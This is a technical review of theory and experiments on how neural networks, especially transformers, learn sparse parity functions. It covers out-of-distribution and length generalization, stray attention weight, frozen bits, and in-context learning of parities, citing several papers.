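Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider a true function f and a learned function h that each depend on at most k of the d input bits. Let A be the set of bits, at most 2k in total, that f or h uses. They prove that if h fits a large enough training set, then with high probability it errs on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the training distribution. The same bound holds for every other distribution in which the bits in A have the same joint distribution, however the remaining bits change, because whether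 h and f disagree on an input depends only on the bits in A.

The learner needs on the order of (v + k log d)/ε examples, up to a logarithmic factor, where v measures how flexible the allowed functions of k bits are. If the learner considers only parities, v is zero because there is only one function for each set of bits.

The condition has to cover the bits that h uses as well as those that f uses. Suppose the true function f is x₁, and x₂ is +1 throughout training. Then h = x₁x₂ fits every training example but is wrong on every input with x₂ = −1.

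Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version for distributions that match only approximately on A. If every event that is reasonably likely in testing was at least r times as likely in training, the required number of examples grows by a factor of about 1/r. The same reasoning, with r = ρ, gives the earlier limit of e/ρ on the uniform error of a network trained on a mixture.

If we knew that h was k-sparse, a low enough error on uniform inputs would show that it computes the k-parity correctly on every input. As before, a function that leaves out a relevant bit is wrong on half of all inputs. A function that uses exactly the bits in S is wrong on a multiple of 1/2^k of them, so if its error is below 1/2^k, it makes no errors. For k = 3, any 3-sparse function with accuracy above 87.5% would be correct on every input, whatever distribution it comes from.

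A trained transformer does not necessarily compute a k-sparse function. Softmax attention gives every position some weight, and training does not force the later layers to cancel the contribution of the irrelevant bits.

### Stray attention

Suppose d = 100 and S = {1, 2}, and a transformer multiplies the outputs of two heads. Each head gives its own relevant bit a weight of 0.4 and spreads the other 0.6 equally over the remaining 99 positions, about 0.006 each. On uniform inputs, the combined contribution of those 99 positions to a head's output has a standard deviation of 0.6/√99, or about 0.06. This contribution would have to exceed 0.4 in size to reverse the output's sign. The transformer is therefore wrong on about 4 uniform inputs in a trillion, and both the attention map and the flip test clearly identify S.

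When bit 1 is +1 and all other bits are −1, the first head outputs 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which has the opposite sign to its own bit. The second head outputs about −0.99. The product of the two outputs is positive, but the true label is −1.

Such inputs are extremely rare among uniform strings, but they become common if most bits are −1. The table shows what happens when each bit is independently −1 with probability p:

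| p | Error of the transformer | Error of always answering +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 0 | 50% |
| 0.7 | less than 0.1% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 7% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 18% |

At p = 0.9, the stray weight overrides a relevant bit of +1 nearly every time, so the transformer outputs +1 on almost all inputs. It performs hardly better than a constant function, even though it has the right bits and the right rule for combining them.

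The model would be correct on every input if each head gave more than half its attention to its own bit, as in Han and Ghoshdastidar's theorem. In the example, the relevant position's attention score is 4.2 higher than the others, and a lead of just over 4.6 would be enough. A test on uniform inputs can't distinguish the two models, since both have essentially 100% accuracy.

Aaronson and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this transformer, because its output depends on all 100 bits. A second version of the theorem covers functions that use every bit but only through a few weighted sums, as this transformer does through its two heads. The guarantee here requires the heads' outputs and the two relevant bits to have the same joint distribution in training and testing. Sorting the irrelevant bits of every test string would meet this condition, because those bits all have the same stray weight,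 but making most bits −1 would not. The number of examples needed also grows in proportion to d in this version, rather than log d.

Aaronson and colleagues give an example of the same problem in real data. They trained logistic regression models to predict whether people in California earned more than $50,000, and tested them on new Californians and on Texans. A penalty on the weights controlled how many of the 711 input columns each model used. With about 100 columns, accuracy averaged over the two classes was 87.5% on Californians and 86.8% on Texans. With about 700 columns, it was 87.6% on Californians but 77.3% on Texans. They present this as an association because they don't know which columns matter and didn't check the theorem's condition.

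### A relevant bit that never changes in training

If a relevant bit is constant in the training data, fitting the data perfectly doesn't determine the bit's role. For example, if the label is x₁x₂ and x₁ = +1 in every training example, the label always equals x₂. The data would be the same if x₂ were the true function and bit 1 were irrelevant. A learner that prefers functions of fewer bits would therefore choose x₂ in both cases, which is correct only if bit 1 is irrelevant.

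Someone who knew that k = 2 could still find S, since x₁x₂ is the only 2-parity that fits. Gradient descent does not use that information. As described earlier, Abbe and colleagues found that networks tend to learn the lowest-degree function that fits, which here is x₂. More generally, the learned function has the form

(1 − a)·x₂ + a·x₁x₂

where a = 0 gives the lowest-degree function and a = 1 the parity. On the unseen inputs, where x₁ = −1, this equals (1 − 2a)·x₂, while the correct answer is −x₂. The sign is wrong on every unseen input unless a exceeds 1/2. With a = 0, the network is right on exactly half of all uniform inputs, and flipping bit 1 never changes its answer.

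Abbe and colleagues measured a for 2-parities on 16 bits, varying the positions of the two relevant bits and freezing one of them. In transformers where every position could attend to every other, a was negligible wherever the bits were. In transformers where each position could attend only to earlier ones, a was at most 0.17 with positional embeddings. Without them, a reached 0.55 when the relevant bits were the first two and the first was frozen, and 0.47 when they were the last two and the last was frozen, but it was close to zero for most other placements.

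A value of 0.55 gives an output of −0.1·x₂ on the unseen inputs, which has the right sign but is close to zero. The effect depends strongly on position, so it probably comes from the attention mask and not from learning the parity rule.

The number of irrelevant bits also affected what the transformer learned. When the input contained only the four bits of a 4-parity, and one of them was frozen, the transformer almost recovered the true function. When a few irrelevant bits were added, it learned the product of the three unfrozen relevant bits. Abbe and colleagues suggest that other biases of the architecture may dominate when nearly every bit is relevant.

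Training data can also vary every bit but omit certain combinations. Suppose k = 3 and no training input contains more than one −1. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 then fits perfectly, giving +1 when all three bits are +1 and −1 when one of them is −1. With two −1s it gives −3, but the correct label is +1. Its sign is correct on 5/8 of uniformly random inputs. The learned function still reveals S, unlike in the frozen-bit example, because each relevant bit has a flip rate of 1/4 and each irrelevant bit has a rate of zero.

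Abbe and colleagues proved that if training inputs contain at most r bits equal to −1, some polynomial of degree r or less always fits the training data. For a k-parity, the lowest-degree fit has a mean squared error of at least the square of the number of ways to choose r items from k − 1, because the polynomial grows very large outside the region it was fitted to. For k = 10 and r = 3, this bound is 84², or 7,056, while a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

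They use the number of −1s as a stand-in for input length, since multiplying by +1 doesn't change a product. When they trained an MLP on the parity of all 15 bits, lowering the maximum number of −1s in the training inputs led to a learned function with less of the full parity and more low-degree terms.

### Longer inputs

For strings that are actually longer, the result depends on where the relevant bits are. If S stays at {1, 2} and the string only gains irrelevant bits, the transformer has to ignore the additional positions. Even if it gives them the same low scores as the old irrelevant ones, their combined weight grows. For the two-head transformer above, accuracy on uniform inputs falls as follows:

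| Length d | Weight on each head's own bit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0.0066 | 74% |
| 100,000 | 0.00066 | 58% |

This calculation assumes better scores than the model may produce on longer inputs. If the model learned a separate embedding for each position, the embeddings for positions beyond the training length received no training.

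If some relevant bits lie beyond the training length, the training data contain no information about them. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that a learner that picks the lowest-degree function fitting the training data ignores every bit beyond that length. In its set-up, a short string is a long one whose later bits are all +1. Setting a later bit to +1 in the learned function doesn't change its outputs on the training data and makes the function simpler, so the simplest fit can't contain such a bit.

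#### When the input marks the relevant bits

The input can also indicate which bits matter. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. Its theorem concerns an idealized model that attends directly to sets of k tokens. The model scores every set of k positions, converts the scores into weights with softmax, and uses these to average the values it computes from the sets. With k = 1, this is an ordinary attention head.

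The theorem guarantees that good performance on short strings carries over to longer ones if several conditions hold. The number of relevant tokens, k, must stay the same at every length. Positions may affect the scores only through the distances between them, so shifting a set along the string doesn't change its score. The relevant tokens must also lie within a window of fixed size, and the training strings must be at least four times as long as that window. Golowich and colleagues show that dropping any of the main assumptions can make transfer fail.

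The theorem doesn't cover an ordinary sparse parity with fixed positions. If the model uses only the distances between positions, it can't distinguish bits 2 and 5 from bits 3 and 6 unless the tokens themselves differ. The theorem also assumes that the set of relevant bits can appear anywhere in the string.

The window is a strong restriction, but position coupling can remove it. It gives the same position number to tokens that belong together, however far apart they are. For example, in string reversal, each output token gets the number of the input token it copies. Golowich and colleagues prove that with an idealized form of position coupling, the theorem applies to distant tokens as long as their new position numbers are close together.

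They tested the role of k with a modified parity task in which a marker token precedes each bit. Exactly k of the markers belong to a special group, and the label is the parity of the bits that follow those markers, so the relevant positions can differ between examples. The transformer used rotary embeddings, which encode relative positions, and trained on sequences of 20 to 50 tokens, which contain 10 to 25 bits. They left random gaps in the position numbering so that the model encountered large position numbers without seeing long strings.

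Models trained on values of k up to 4, 6 or 8 remained nearly perfect on sequences of up to 500 tokens, as long as k did not exceed its training maximum. Above that maximum, accuracy fell rapidly even at the training lengths. The models had apparently learned how the label alternates only for the counts they had seen. Models trained on values of k up to 10 or 12 were nearly perfect at the training lengths, but they generalized less well to long sequences for the larger values of k.

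These results show that a transformer can keep selecting a few marked bits from a string ten times longer than any in training. The markers remove the need to search for S, so the results don't establish that it can keep using hidden positions.

Golowich and colleagues also trained transformers with position coupling to compute the parity of a whole string by writing running parities. Different versions of the model wrote a running parity after every one, two, three or four bits, so each value depended on the previous one and that many new bits. All versions were nearly perfect at the training lengths, but those with fewer bits per step did better on longer strings, even though they had to write more steps correctly.

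### A new set of bits in every prompt

In all the experiments so far with an unmarked S, the set was the same in training and testing, so the network could store it in its parameters. In-context learning prevents this by using a newly chosen S in each prompt. The prompt contains a series of labelled strings followed by one unlabelled string. The network's parameters stay fixed while it processes the prompt, so it has to infer S from the labelled strings.

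In principle, this could be easier than finding S through gradient descent. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* notes that its hardness result relies on the network processing each example separately. A transformer that reads all the examples in one prompt can compare them through attention.

Transformers had already learned other sparse functions this way. According to *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), they learned weighted sums of 3 out of 20 inputs about as well as Lasso, a standard statistical method for such problems. But each relevant input in a weighted sum is informative on its own, unlike the relevant bits in a parity function.

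#### The failure on parity

In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on prompts of 140 strings. Each string was a single token, so attention operated across examples, not across bits. On the last string, the transformers were 53.7% accurate for strings of d = 10 bits with k = 2 relevant bits, and 49.1% for d = 20 and k = 3. Four other architectures did no better. The same transformers learned logical ANDs perfectly.

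The score of 53.7% isn't evidence that the model learned anything from the examples. With d = 10 and k = 2, a model can reach 55.5% by using only the last string and predicting the label that most of the 45 possible pairs of bits would give.

The prompts contained more than enough information to identify S, which takes about 6 bits for the 45 possible sets in the smaller problem and 11 bits for the 1,140 in the larger. A feed-forward network trained by gradient descent on a single prompt's examples was 100% accurate on the smaller problem but stayed at chance on the larger one.

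The transformers did succeed when every prompt began with a teaching sequence, a short list of examples that uniquely identifies the function. For a k-parity, k examples are enough, such as k strings of 0s and 1s that each contain a single 1, at a different relevant position. After this sequence, the transformers labelled all later strings correctly. They could therefore apply a parity to new strings once the examples made S obvious, but had not learned to search for S in random examples.

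#### Training on several kinds of task

A year later, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, showed that the failure on small parities came from training and not from what a transformer can represent. They used d = 10 and 120 strings per prompt. When they trained on 2-parities or 3-parities alone, the transformer had not left the plateau after a million steps. They then mixed parity prompts with prompts for other tasks, such as fitting linear and quadratic functions of real numbers:

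| Tasks trained together | Steps to learn 2-parities | Steps to learn 3-parities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 1,000,000 | more than 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 43,900 | 82,600 |
| 3 | 7,100 | 14,900 |
| 6 | 3,000 | 5,000 |

The batch size stayed the same, so with six tasks the transformer saw only a sixth as many prompts of each kind per step. Kim and colleagues attribute the speed-up to a structure that the tasks share and that the model learns faster from a mixture. They found that during the plateau the model gives the best answer it can without using the examples, which explains why its accuracy on 2-parities was about 55% and not 50%. The other tasks may therefore teach it to start using the examples. But adding these tasks did not shorten the plateau on a task based on random automata.

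With d = 10, there are only 45 sets of two bits and 120 sets of three, and the training prompts drew on all of them. The transformer may have learned to pick the right set from a list it had effectively memorized. Success on these prompts doesn't show that it could identify a set that never occurred in training.

#### Sets that never occurred in training

In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a transformer on sets of relevant bits that they had kept out of training. When the examples contained only final labels, the transformer did only slightly better than chance on these unseen sets, no matter how many other sets it had trained on. When each example also included the running parities of its relevant bits, accuracy on unseen sets became nearly perfect.

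For d = 15, training on about 122 bit sets was enough for more than 95% accuracy on unseen sets, whether k was 3 or 7. For k = 7, that is less than 2% of the 6,435 possible sets. Abedsoltan and colleagues explain that each step adds one of d bits, so the training data has to include each bit at each step, not every complete set. They proved that a purpose-built learner needs on the order of d log d randomly chosen training sets, and the number the transformer needed grew at a similar rate.

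To look for S inside the network, they also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal vectors, to predict which relevant bit the transformer was about to add. For k = 3 and d between 10 and 20, the probe was right 91% to 100% of the time, compared with 5% to 10% for random guessing. A probe alone shows only that the information is present, but the transformer also answered correctly for unseen sets, which it could hardly have done without using that information. Flipping bits of the last string while leaving the examples unchanged would directly test whether the transformer uses it on a particular prompt.

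The running parities let the transformer identify the relevant bits one at a time, as in ordinary training with intermediate steps, and whoever wrote the prompt already had to know S.

The choice of bit sets used in training also mattered. With d = 10 and k = 3, Abedsoltan and colleagues left out every set that contained both bit 4 and bit 6, and the transformer still reached 96.2% accuracy on those sets. When they left out every set in which bit 5 was the second relevant bit, accuracy on the omitted sets was only 45.6%, although the transformer had seen bit 5 in first and third place. It had learned which bits could occur at each step without learning that any bit could occur at any of them.
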